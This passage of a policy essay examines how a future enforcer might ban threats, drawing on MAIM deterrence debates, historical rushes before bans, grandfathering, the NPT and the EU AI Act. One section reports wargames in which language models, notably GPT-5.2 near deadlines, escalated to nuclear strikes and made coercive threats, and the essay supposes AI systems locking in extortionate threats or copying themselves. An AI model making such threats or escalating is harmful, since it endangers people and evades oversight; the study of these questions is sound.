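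Many critics doubt this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible, because without nuclear weapons neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. There is also no obvious threshold at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it, which is a reason to race faster in secret, so the doctrine could encourage the rush it is meant to stop. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has an advantage, since both sides would slow down together. But if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which would be dangerously unstable.

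*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that MAIM also needs states to observe each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. In the example above, if X can't tell whether the project's chance of success is 20% or 50%, it may attack unnecessarily or wait until it is too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that stability requires each side to have enough visibility and ability to sabotage, but points out that states could deliberately increase both.

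Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that states would probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommended it, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into a stable form of deterrence. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the first claim some support. In its model, the United States and China would both grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. The model is a Prisoner's Dilemma, though, so its assumptions partly determine this result.

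Both sides of this debate expect states to act before a rival dominates. They disagree about whether announcing this in advance makes war less likely, and the answer probably depends on how quickly states lose the ability to sabotage their rivals. A state that keeps this ability for years can issue a warning and wait to see whether its rival responds, but one that keeps it for only months has to decide before it knows much and may be tempted to hand the decision to an automatic system. States may also clash over something else first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

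The clearest alternative is to make the agreement enforceable. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that other countries would not mind a rival building superintelligence if they could be sure the rival would share the benefits and leave them alone. The essay suggests making such a promise credible with better lie detection, to show whether leaders mean what they sign, and with AI systems that would refuse to help their own country overpower others. Neither exists yet in a form that a rival could trust.

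Another approach is to make threats less profitable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster however the AI race goes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it down, partly by making its AI industry and defences more resilient. In the timing model, if resilience cut what A could get from B from 40 to 20, A would gain only 5 by hurrying, and with no fine it would hurry only if the chance of an enforcer were above 0.72. This would work without A having to believe anything about what a future enforcer will do.

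## How people behaved in the run-up to earlier bans

The timing model predicts that if people expect a ban to spare whatever they did before it, many of them will act before it takes effect, especially those who can do so quickly and with little effort or expense. Past bans provide a partial test, because governments have often announced them in advance. The responses have ranged from a rush to act to almost nothing.

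| Case | First notice | When the rule applied | Earlier conduct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slave imports into the United States | Constitution of 1787 | 1 January 1808 | Spared |
| Assault weapons in the United States | Senate vote in late 1993 | 13 September 1994 | Spared |
| Nuclear tests | Treaty talks from January 1994 | Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996 | Spared |
| Logging in woodpecker habitat | Endangered Species Act of 1973 | The day the bird settles on the land | Spared |
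| Sulphur dioxide from US power plants | Proposal in summer 1989 | 1 January 1995 | Spared |

### Slave ships, guns and nuclear tests

The US Constitution barred Congress from banning slave imports before 1808, so slave traders had twenty years' notice of the earliest date a ban could take effect. South Carolina had closed its own ports to the trade in 1787 but reopened them in December 1803. Charleston's customs records show about 5,400 captive Africans arriving in 1804 and about 15,700 in 1807. Congress passed the ban in March 1807, and it took effect on the first day the Constitution allowed. The ban did not free anyone who had arrived earlier, so planters who bought people in 1807 could keep them.

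The approaching federal ban probably enlarged South Carolina's rush to import enslaved people, but it didn't create the rush by itself. Every other state had the same twenty years' notice, and none of them allowed imports in these years. In South Carolina the trade was already legal and profitable. The United States bought Louisiana in 1803, which opened a huge new market for enslaved labour, and cotton was spreading. Merchants also needed time to fit out ships after the ports reopened, so imports would have started low in 1804 even without a ban ahead. The state's legislature also kept debating whether to close the ports again, so traders had a local ban to worry about as well as the federal one.

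Gun makers had months rather than decades to prepare for the 1994 law. It banned the manufacture and sale of certain semi-automatic weapons, some by name and others by their features, along with magazines that hold more than ten rounds. Anything made before the law took effect stayed legal to own and resell, so manufacturers could keep producing until the last day. They made roughly 200,000 of the main affected guns in 1994, compared with about 90,000 a year over the previous five years.

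Prices rose by around half before the ban and then fell back to about their old level, probably because makers and dealers had stockpiled more guns than people wanted to buy. Anyone who bought late hoping to resell at a profit was disappointed. Threateners who all hurry to extort the same victim could likewise spoil the gain they are rushing for. The ban doesn't explain all of the rise in production, though, since Americans were buying unusually large numbers of guns of every kind in 1993 and 1994.

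The nuclear test ban is the only one of these cases in which the actors were states with no authority above them. France had stopped testing in 1992, but after Jacques Chirac became president in 1995, it carried out six tests between September 1995 and January 1996, then stopped for good. The French government said it needed the results to finish a warhead and to simulate explosions on computers once testing was over. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996 and announced a halt after its test of 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

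France fits the idea of a rush fairly well, because its stated reasons for testing included the approaching ban, though a different president might have kept the pause. China is a weaker case because it never joined the other powers' pause, and its two tests a year were no more than it had carried out in 1992.

The United States didn't rush to test before the nuclear test ban. A 1992 law allowed it up to fifteen more tests before a cut-off at the end of September 1996, but it carried out none. Russia and Britain didn't test in that period either, although Britain had little choice because it relied on the American test site. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests, while China had carried out fewer than fifty, so one more test was worth much more to China. If threats follow the same pattern, the agents most likely to hurry are those whose preparations are incomplete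 and who can't finish them any other way.

### Cutting down trees before the woodpecker arrives

The red-cockaded woodpecker lives in old pine forests in the southeastern United States. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to harm a listed species, and regulators have counted damage to its habitat as harm since 1975. A landowner who cuts down trees that shelter a colony can face fines of up to $50,000 and a year in prison for each violation. But if no woodpeckers live there, the owner may cut down every tree, even to keep the birds away.

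Each owner faces a ban that applies to their own land and starts on an unknown day. Under the federal guidelines of 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Estimates of the timber income lost on 200 acres ranged from $30,000 to $200,000. The woodpeckers prefer to nest in pines more than 70 years old and can fly up to 15 miles to find a new home, so an owner with ageing trees near a known colony has the most reason to worry.

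Suppose a stand of pines is worth $100,000 today and gains 5% a year as it grows, but would become worthless to the owner if a woodpecker arrived. If the chance of that is 3% a year, the stand will be worth $101,850 on average after a year, so the owner does better by waiting. If the chance is 10%, the average falls to $94,500, and the owner does better by cutting now. Cutting now becomes more profitable than waiting once the chance passes about 4.8%.

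Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether landowners logged early to avoid restrictions protecting red-cockaded woodpeckers. They used records of more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina from 1984 to 1990, and estimated each owner's risk of restrictions from the plot's distance to known woodpecker colonies. The closer a plot was to the woodpeckers, the more likely the owner was to log it, and the younger the trees were when cut.

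Lueck and Michael's woodpecker study is better evidence than the simple before-and-after figures for slaves and guns, because it compares owners who faced different risks under the same law in the same years. It covers only land that could suit the woodpecker, in an area where no other endangered species affected logging. Colonies weren't assigned to plots at random, so land near them may differ in some way the study didn't measure. Still, if woodpeckers had no effect on owners, one might expect the plots near them to have older trees, which the birds look for.

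Some of this was deliberate. In 1996 the National Association of Home Builders published a guide for developers that called keeping land unfit for protected species the "scorched earth" technique and the surest way to avoid trouble with the Act. The plot records suggest that such behaviour was more common, at least for this bird, than other writers thought. They believed it was confined to a few famous cases.

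A second study, *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006), looked at building instead of logging. Regulators had marked land near Tucson, Arizona, as habitat for a small owl, and List and colleagues estimated that owners developed it about a year sooner than they otherwise would have. The land also lost value when the government published the habitat map, which suggests that buyers took the coming restrictions seriously. The 2006 version is a draft, and List and colleagues called its results "quite preliminary".

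In the running example, acting even one year sooner can decide whether A binds itself before the enforcer arrives. The owl case also shows that a regulator can start a rush by publishing its plans. The map showed owners exactly which land the government wanted to protect, and so who might lose permission to build. An enforcer that published a list of the kinds of threat it meant to ban would likewise show threateners which ones to make first.

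In 1995 the US Fish and Wildlife Service partly remedied early cutting in woodpecker habitat by introducing Safe Harbor agreements. Under these, an owner protects the birds already on the land and faces no further restrictions if more arrive, which removes the reason to cut early. An enforcer couldn't copy this directly, because it would have to promise to tolerate any new threats that A made later. The closest alternative is to compensate agents that give up threats, but then, as discussed earlier, everyone wants to look threatening.

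These findings may not apply to all species. *Anti-Conservation Incentives*, published by the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of federal regulation, lists four studies in which the Endangered Species Act changed what landowners did in ways that harmed habitat. *Perverse Incentives and the Endangered Species Act*, published by Resources, refers to data on three species, all of them contentious. Researchers choose species like these because the conflict with owners is sharp and the land is valuable. Lueck and Michael gave the value of the timber as one reason for choosing the woodpecker. Owners of poor grazing land with a rare plant on it may not rush to clear habitat before restrictions apply.

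### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

Coal is the best-documented case of a rush that mostly didn't happen. In 2008 the economist Hans-Werner Sinn warned of a "green paradox": owners of coal, oil and gas who expect climate policy to reduce their future sales have a reason to sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, people burn more, and the policy increases pollution before reducing it. A threatener that expects a ban has the same reason to act before it takes effect.

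Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012), in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, tested the idea on the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in November 1990. Its first phase began in January 1995 and covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units, which left just over four years in which everyone knew the limits were coming. If Sinn was right, three things should have happened in those years:

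- The price of coal should have fallen.
- The affected plants should have burned more of it.
- They should have switched towards coal with more sulphur, since that coal had the most value to lose.

They used monthly records of coal deliveries to power plants from 1986 to 1994. To separate the effect of the announcement from other changes in the industry, they compared the affected plants with plants in the same states that already had to meet federal limits. Those plants had little room to respond to cheaper coal, so their behaviour gives a rough idea of what would have happened without the announcement.

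Only the first prediction clearly held. Coal on the spot market, where buyers pay the current price instead of one fixed in a long contract, was about 9% cheaper in 1990–92 than in 1987–89, and the discount for high-sulphur coal grew by about 40%. However, there was no comparison group for prices, and the drop depends a good deal on 1988, when prices were unusually high. Leaving that year out shrinks the drop from about 14 cents per million Btu (a unit of heat) to between 8 and 9. An earlier study did find that coal companies' shares fell when Bush announced the plan in June 1989, so investors at least seem to have expected lower sales.

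The affected plants as a group didn't burn more coal than the comparison plants. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a rise of about 10% in 1991 or 1992, but there is no sign of a large one. Contrary to the theory, the affected plants bought spot-market coal with roughly 5% to 7% less sulphur, relative to the comparison plants, from 1991 onwards, four years before they had to.

Plants that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market did respond as Sinn predicted, increasing their purchases by about 14% to 17% compared with other affected plants. They were free to buy more when the price fell. But most plants had long contracts, averaging about ten years, and mines and plants largely stuck to them even when market prices changed.

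Di Maria and colleagues suggest other reasons for the weak response. Four years was too short to justify building new capacity, particularly at old plants close to retirement. Most plants ran at nearly full power all the time and couldn't burn much more. Some states also made plants submit advance plans for meeting the new limits, and those plants bought noticeably cleaner coal than other affected plants.

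The programme's rules may also have helped, although this is an inference. The government based each unit's emission allowances on the fuel it had burned in 1985–87, so a plant couldn't earn a larger share by burning more coal after the announcement. Using 1991–94 instead would have given every plant a reason to burn as much as it could.

The pre-approval result is the most interesting one for the enforcer. Plants that had to show their regulators how they would comply began to comply before they were required to. If the powers negotiating over an enforcer had to explain to each other, during the window, how they would wind down their existing threats, some of them might start to do so before the ban took effect. But great powers can refuse to give such an explanation, unlike utilities in the 1990s, which already had state regulators watching them.

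### How much of this carries over to threats

In all five cases, the rule exempted what people had done before it applied. Landowners kept the money from the timber, gun owners kept their guns, and France kept its test data. In the timing model's terms, the chance of a fine for old conduct was close to zero. The cases therefore suggest that people often rush to act before a ban when they expect to be exempt and can act with little effort or expense. They can't show whether the prospect of punishment would stop people from rushing, which matters most to an enforcer designing its rules.

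In the coal plant and woodpecker cases, the people who rushed were also those who could act within weeks or months using things they already had: mature trees, an idle production line, or a buyer free to purchase on the open market. People who were tied up in contracts or already running at full capacity mostly did nothing. This suggests that a rush to lock in threats would favor simple mechanisms that an agent can set up with its existing weapons or money. It also suggests that AI systems are more likely to rush than governments, because software may be able to bind itself in hours, while a government usually needs months to agree on anything new.

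A rush to make threats before a ban could be weaker or stronger than past rushes to make goods. A rifle made in August 1994, just before the US assault weapons ban, kept its value afterwards and could be sold to many buyers. A threat is worth something only if a particular victim gives in, and the victim can prepare, refuse or call for help, which should weaken the rush. But threateners are in a commitment race, where the second to commit may get nothing, and that could strengthen the rush. Gun makers weren't in such a race, because each extra rifle lowered the value of the others only a little.

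The enforcers of these bans were also weaker or more constrained than a post-AI enforcer might be. The US government was far stronger than any landowner or gun maker, but courts and politics limited what it could do to them, and hardly anyone expected it to punish conduct that had been legal at the time. The test-ban treaty had no enforcer with power over the nuclear states, and it has still not entered into force. None of these people had to worry about what an overwhelmingly powerful authority might later do to them for behaving badly before a ban. Someone with that worry might hold back, or might use their threats to try to stop such an authority from taking power, which no gun maker could have hoped to do.

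Finally, bans that set off a rush are more likely to be remembered, because a rush leaves customs records, court cases and angry neighbours, while a period without one leaves nothing to study. Di Maria and colleagues described their paper as the first empirical test of the green paradox, after years of theory about it. The real share of bans that set off a rush is probably lower than a list like this one suggests.

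### Language models facing a deadline

The nuclear crisis games in *AI Arms and Influence* are closer to the subject in one respect, because the players threaten each other. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, ran 21 games with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw each option described in words but not its score, which ranged from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

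Nine games had no deadline beyond a general limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at that point won. The models had this information from the start.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak score was 175 in open-ended games, the level at which a state moves short-range nuclear weapons towards the front. With a deadline it was 900, between threatening to destroy the enemy's cities and giving a final warning before doing so. The model used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost every open-ended game against another model but won six out of eight with a deadline.

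The other two models barely changed. Claude's median peak was about 850 with or without a deadline, and Gemini's average move was almost exactly as aggressive in both cases. Both were already aggressive without a deadline, so they had less room to change, but the effect of deadlines still comes largely from one model out of three.

GPT-5.2's stated reasoning is close to that of the threatener in the window. On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind and noted that "there is no future turn to recover". It judged nuclear use extremely dangerous but thought the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched a limited strike and won. Half of the deadline games ended at the limit or within two turns of it, much as a known date produced a late burst of threats in the timing model.

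Payne's games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones. The open-ended games were about alliances and shifting power. In one deadline game, the leaders heard that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another, defeat meant the end of the regime and "all options must be considered". These scenarios might have pushed a model towards nuclear weapons even with unlimited time, and Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He does mention that in earlier rounds, when the game didn't enforce its deadline, GPT-5.2 held back even after being told that survival depended on striking first. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered, but he gives no figures for those rounds.

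The evidence also has smaller problems. GPT-5.2 played only six open-ended games and eight with a deadline. It reached all-out nuclear war twice, but both times a built-in accident rule raised its choice to that level, once from 950 and once from 725. Newer versions have since replaced all three models, and nobody knows whether they would behave the same way.

For an enforcer, the most important finding may be how badly GPT-5.2's opponents misjudged it. Claude and Gemini both expected it to stay restrained as the deadline approached because it had been restrained earlier. In one game, Claude was close to total victory at turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities and won. An agent's record of never making threats may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave near the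 end of the window, and a list of likely threateners based on past conduct could miss some of the most dangerous ones.

In these games, the models made 285 clear conditional threats ("if you do this, we will do that"), and the other side backed down in the next turn after only 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats, seven times as many as Claude, and often failed to carry them out. Actual nuclear strikes did no better, with opponents de-escalating after 4 of the 28 that Payne could follow up. He doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it is hard to say whether the threats had any effect. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even a symbolic one. If real AI systems conceded as rarely, victims would rarely give in, and in the timing model A gains little by hurrying when B is unlikely to give in. But if A bound itself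 anyway, it would probably carry out the harm.

The models couldn't bind themselves in these games. They often announced a threat and then did something else, so the games test the temptation to escalate before time runs out, not the temptation to commit. The games also ended at the deadline, so a model that used nuclear weapons on the last turn faced no trial or fine, just as the gun makers and landowners faced none. The games could easily be changed to continue under an enforcer that punishes some of what happened before it arrived, with the models told in advance how likely punishment is. If GPT-5.2 or its successors then held back on the last turn, that would be the first direct evidence on the question the historical cases leave open.

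## Exempting threats made before the ban

All five bans in the previous section left earlier conduct alone, and an enforcer could likewise exempt threats made before its ban. Lawyers call this kind of exemption grandfathering. The word comes from voting laws that several southern US states passed around 1900. These imposed literacy tests but exempted men whose ancestors could vote in the mid-1860s, when almost no Black men in the South could.

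An exemption for A could cover any of the four moments at which a ban might apply:

| The enforcer excuses A for | What A may do | Effect on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Binding itself in year 1 | Escape a fine for the original act | None directly, since the act is over |
| Keeping the mechanism in force | Leave the off switch alone, if there is one | B stays under threat |
| Carrying out the harm | Let the mechanism fire in year 6 without penalty | B loses 100 if it refuses |
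| Collecting the payment | Receive the 40 and keep it | B loses 40 if it pays |

The enforcer can choose differently in each row. Excusing A for binding itself spares A a punishment and does B no further harm, though it may encourage others to do the same. Excusing A for keeping the mechanism in force leaves the threat in place, which matters most if A still has an off switch, because A would then have no reason to use it. If A has no switch, excusing the harm only saves A from a fine or from having to compensate B. In the last row, the enforcer can still let B pay and then take the money back from A. If the enforcer excuses A in all four rows, both sides end up where they would have been without an enforcer.

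### Reasons to spare old threats

A broke no rule in year 1, because the ban did not exist yet. When the US Congress tightened pollution controls in 1977, it spared existing plants on similar grounds. According to Hsu (2006), supporters argued that a sudden change would frustrate the owners' expectations, and that democratic governments don't change the rules in the middle of the game. Steven Shavell, who studies the economics of law, argues in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change* (2014) that people can rarely insure themselves against a new law, because it affects everyone in the same position at once. He concludes that gentler changes are generally better.

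Fairness is a better argument against punishing A for what it did in year 1 than for letting the threat continue. Unlike the plant owners, who had built something useful, A built a device for extorting B and could have guessed that a future authority would object. Even for power plants, *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation* (Nash and Revesz, 2007) concludes that fairness doesn't justify an exemption without significant limits.

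Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, asked when an exemption leaves society better off. Suppose a factory has a safety device that cuts the chance of an accident to 7%, and an accident would do $700,000 of damage. A better device costs $20,000 and would cut the chance to 5%. Switching would save the factory's neighbours $14,000 on average, less than it costs, so the law should exempt the factory. A new factory, which has no device yet, should buy the better one. If instead an accident would do $900,000 of damage and a $22,000 device would cut the chance to 4%, the average saving is $27,000, and the old factory should switch too. But if removing the old device costs another $8,000, switching costs $30,000, and the old factory should be exempt.

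The basic argument depends on the old device doing some good, and A's mechanism does none. But Shavell also finds that an exemption can make sense even where people had taken no precautions, if changing over is expensive enough. Dismantling a mechanism that might fire can be very expensive.

The enforcer may do better to study a mechanism before tampering with it, and a temporary exemption would allow time for that. Suppose B loses 5 units a year to a device with no deadline, 4 from doing what A demands and 1 from the chance that the device goes off by accident. If B would lose 100 units from a failed attempt to dismantle it, waiting another year is worthwhile only while study still cuts the chance of failure by more than five percentage points a year.

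Shavell sees no need for an exemption where the law makes people pay for the harm they cause, because they will then weigh the cost of changing against the cost of not changing. An enforcer could charge A the 5 a year that its device costs B and let A decide whether to dismantle it. If dismantling would cost A 30, A would dismantle the device if A expected it to last more than six years. This works only if A still has an off switch, cares about money and has enough to pay.

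An exemption can also make the enforcer easier to create, because A would otherwise have a reason to oppose the ban. Richard Revesz, quoted by Harvey (2016), describes exempting existing polluters as a way to buy their support "or at least to blunt the opposition". In the first section's example, a power equally likely to be threatener or victim loses 38.5 on average without a ban. If A and B are negotiating with three other powers, those three stand to gain about 115 in total from a ban. They could let A keep its 40, refund B, and still be well ahead.

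The danger is that nobody refunds B. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* explains that strict standards for new plants let legislators protect their existing constituents by putting most of the burden on factories not yet built. Future threateners will likewise be absent from the talks over an enforcer, while A may take part. B may be absent too if it is a small state or a group of AI systems that nobody represents, and the negotiators then lose nothing by exempting A.

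Some locked-in threats are also mainly defensive. A small state might have bound itself to ruin any invader. If the enforcer dismantles this deterrent right away, the state has to trust an untested authority to protect it. Leaving such threats in place for a few years would give everyone time to see whether the enforcer works. Deciding which threats are defensive would be hard, because every threatener will say that its own is.

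### How an exemption can make things worse

An exemption rewards agents that made threats before the ban and gives nothing to those that held back. If agents expect this, some will hurry to make threats before the ban, as in the timing model. Shavell notes the same effect for factories, where a firm that would have started up under the new rules may start earlier to qualify for the old ones. He concludes that exemptions make sense less often than they do in his basic model.

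A ban that spares old threats can also leave victims worse off than no ban. Suppose A can still choose in year 6 whether to carry out its threat, and B plans to deter A by threatening to destroy something A values. The ban forbids B's counterthreat because it is new but allows A's threat, so B loses a defence and gains nothing. To avoid this, an enforcer that exempts A would have to either allow B's counterthreat or protect B itself.

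The clearest evidence on how exemptions work comes from American power plants. Under the Clean Air Act, plants built before 1970 were exempt from the standards that newer plants had to meet. A new plant therefore cost more to build and run, which made an old one more valuable. Nash and Revesz argue that this gave owners a reason to keep old plants running longer than they would have with no regulation at all, and an even stronger reason if they could modernise them without losing the exemption.

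Bialek, Gregory and colleagues (2022), in *Still your grandfather's boiler*, measured this for coal boilers. Thirty years after the rules took effect, an exempt boiler was 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year and ran about 800 more hours a year. If the yearly chance of survival were 97% without the exemption and 98.5% with it, 40% of boilers would still be running after thirty years without it and 64% with it. Bialek and colleagues put the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year, though they call this a back-of-the-envelope estimate. Revesz co-wrote both papers, so they aren't independent. But Huber (2011), in *Transition Policy in Environmental Law*, also calls the power-plant exemption a notorious mistake, and warns that in extreme cases such exemptions lead to more pollution than leaving the law unchanged.

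Old threats could gain value in the same way. Suppose A takes 12 a year from B, and keeping the mechanism running costs A 5. Without a ban, a rival might start threatening B too and cut A's share to 4, less than A's costs, and A would give up. If the enforcer bans new threats but exempts A's, no rival can appear, so A keeps the mechanism running. Similarly, since 1986 US civilians have only been able to buy machine guns legally registered by May of that year, and these now sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

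### The five nuclear-weapon states

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest precedent, because a nuclear arsenal is partly a standing threat. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and the five promise not to help them do so. Under Article VI, the five also promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

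The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off date, so by then nobody could rush to beat the deadline. India, which exploded its first device in 1974, could only have joined by giving up its weapons. It has always refused, calling the treaty discriminatory. South Africa did give up its bombs, and joined in 1991.

Without the exemption for existing nuclear powers, there would almost certainly have been no Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it could not take effect until the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had ratified it. But France and China did not join until 1992, even though the exemption covered them too.

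States without nuclear weapons had much the same complaint as B in the counterthreat example, because they were giving up the option of a deterrent while others kept theirs. In June 1968, the United Nations Security Council welcomed promises from the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain to act through the Council to help any such member that faced nuclear attack or the threat of one. Any of the five can now veto Council action.

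The treaty probably did slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Only four other states have them today, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. But all five original nuclear powers still have theirs, because Article VI has no deadline and the treaty doesn't limit the size of an exempt arsenal. The world had about 38,000 warheads in 1970 and around 70,000 in 1986, and it has roughly 12,000 now. Each of the five can also veto any amendment to the treaty. The founding members of an enforcer could easily end up with a similar veto if their own threats were exempt.

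### Treaties signed under threat

For most of history, a state could lawfully force another to sign a treaty by threatening war. In 1966 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drafted a rule that a treaty is void if a state obtained it by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter. The rule later became Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In its commentary, the Commission explained that the rule didn't undo older treaties, because a change in the law on how states may make a treaty doesn't cancel one already made lawfully.

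The American naval base at Guantánamo Bay shows how exempting old threats can also protect what was gained from them. In 1901 Cuba accepted terms that included leasing land for naval stations, because American troops would otherwise have stayed on the island. The lease dates from 1903 and has no end date. Cuba calls it void, but under the Commission's reading, Article 52 doesn't apply to treaties that old. If an enforcer followed the same principle, A could keep collecting under any agreement that B signed under threat before the ban.

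The Commission held that the rule applied at least to treaties made since the Charter took effect, not only to those made after its own draft, because threats of force had been unlawful since 1945. By this logic, A's exemption depends on whether its threat was already illegal in year 1. A state that threatens another with force today is already breaking the Charter. A company or an AI system that threatens to destroy its own assets, or to create suffering in a data centre where no law protects the victims, may not be breaking any rule.

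The Vienna Convention is stricter about what a treaty requires than about how a state got it signed. If a new fundamental rule of international law forbids something an old treaty requires, the treaty ends at that point, but rights the parties have already gained under it can survive if they don't conflict with the new rule. An enforcer could similarly let A keep whatever B paid before the ban but stop A from collecting more.

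### AI systems already on the market

The European Union's AI Act, a more recent example, treats existing products in several ways. Most of these rules are in Article 111, and the EU amended them in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. "High-risk" systems include those used in hiring, credit scoring and border control.

| Type of system or practice | If it existed before the relevant date |
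| --- | --- |
| Banned practices, such as social scoring | No exemption |
| High-risk systems | Exempt unless someone significantly changes the design |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Must comply eventually, even if nobody changes them |
| Systems that generate text, images or sound | Until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output |

The EU exempts older AI systems from its safety requirements but not from its bans on practices it considers intolerable. New bans on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or fake intimate images of real people apply from 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers use as well as sale, so a person who already has such a system breaks the law by using it for this purpose after that date. An enforcer following this model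 would not exempt threats made before its ban. But switching off a banned AI system does no harm, whereas interfering with A's mechanism might trigger the threatened harm.

For high-risk systems, the original cut-off date was 2 August 2026. The amendments took effect six days before it and postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the exemption now covers systems that reach the market before the new dates. The EU delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and the delay gave companies at least sixteen more months to qualify for the exemption.

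According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, if a company lawfully puts one unit on the market before the date, the exemption also covers other units of the same type and model. This is reasonable for medical equipment but would be disastrous for threats, because A could set up one mechanism against B before the ban and then use copies of it against everyone else.

### Limits on an exemption

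The most obvious way to limit an exemption is to give it an expiry date. Shavell thinks a permanent exemption is reasonable for a house that stands too close to the road, since moving it will always be expensive and the benefit will always be small. He thinks it was a mistake for power plants, because old equipment gets more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve. Threats are more like power plants, since an enforcer will probably get better at dismantling threats over time.

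An expiry date is hard to add to an exemption later. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy proposed giving exempt power plants ten years to meet the standards for new ones, and Senator Joseph Lieberman proposed a similar bill. Congress passed neither, according to Varadarajan's *Billboards and Big Utilities* (2003). The enforcer's founders should therefore set the date at the start, while A still wants something from them.

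An expiry date could also tempt A to increase its demands or bring its deadline forward, because A, like Fearon's weakening state, would lose its power on a known day. The exemption should therefore cover only the demands A had already made, and end if A makes a new one.

Registration would help the enforcer tell old threats from new ones. It could give threateners six months to declare their mechanisms and treat any undeclared mechanism it finds later as new. A bluffer might register a threat that doesn't exist to frighten its victim, so the enforcer would have to inspect each registered mechanism. Honest threateners may fear that inspection will reveal how to disable the mechanism. The enforcer might promise not to use what it learns until the exemption expires, but A would have to believe the promise.

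Bans on renewal and enlargement would stop A from keeping an old threat going forever or making it bigger. Under many zoning laws, an old building that breaks a new rule may stay, but it typically loses its exemption if the owner spends more than half the building's value on changes. Shavell criticises the power-plant rules because an old plant often stayed exempt through major work as long as its pollution didn't rise, even when the owner could have cheaply installed modern controls during that work. Similarly, if A has to open its mechanism to replace a part, that may be the safest moment to dismantle it.

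But a strict rule against changes can backfire. *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* found some evidence that owners of old coal plants invested less in them because they feared losing the exemption. A might similarly refuse to repair a faulty sensor, which would make the mechanism more likely to go off by accident. The enforcer should clearly specify which changes make a mechanism safer or weaker, and allow them. The AI Act doesn't define the design changes that end its exemption, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

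An exemption also needs a rule about successors. When the Soviet Union broke up, only Russia inherited its status as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons on their territory and join the treaty as non-nuclear-weapon states. If A is an AI system that later makes ten copies of itself, the enforcer could likewise let only one of them inherit the exemption.

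The cut-off date matters more than any of these limits, because it decides who is exempt. If it is the day the enforcer starts work in year 5, C is exempt, though it bound itself in year 4 because it had heard about the talks. If it is the start of year 3, A is exempt but C isn't. The earlier date removes the reason to rush to make threats during the window, but only if agents believe that the founders will stick to it. It would also help to set the date independently of when enforcement starts. The enforcer will probably be late, and if the two dates were linked, each delay would exempt more threats, as happened with the AI Act.

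Agents might still guess that the date will fall when talks begin, and bind themselves in year 2. The founders could prevent this by setting the date shortly before they first mention the subject in public. The nuclear powers didn't go that far, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both proposed draft treaties in 1965, more than a year before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date. Choosing such an early date would be a mild form of backdating. The next section considers whether an enforcer may go further and punish threats made before anyone had banned them.

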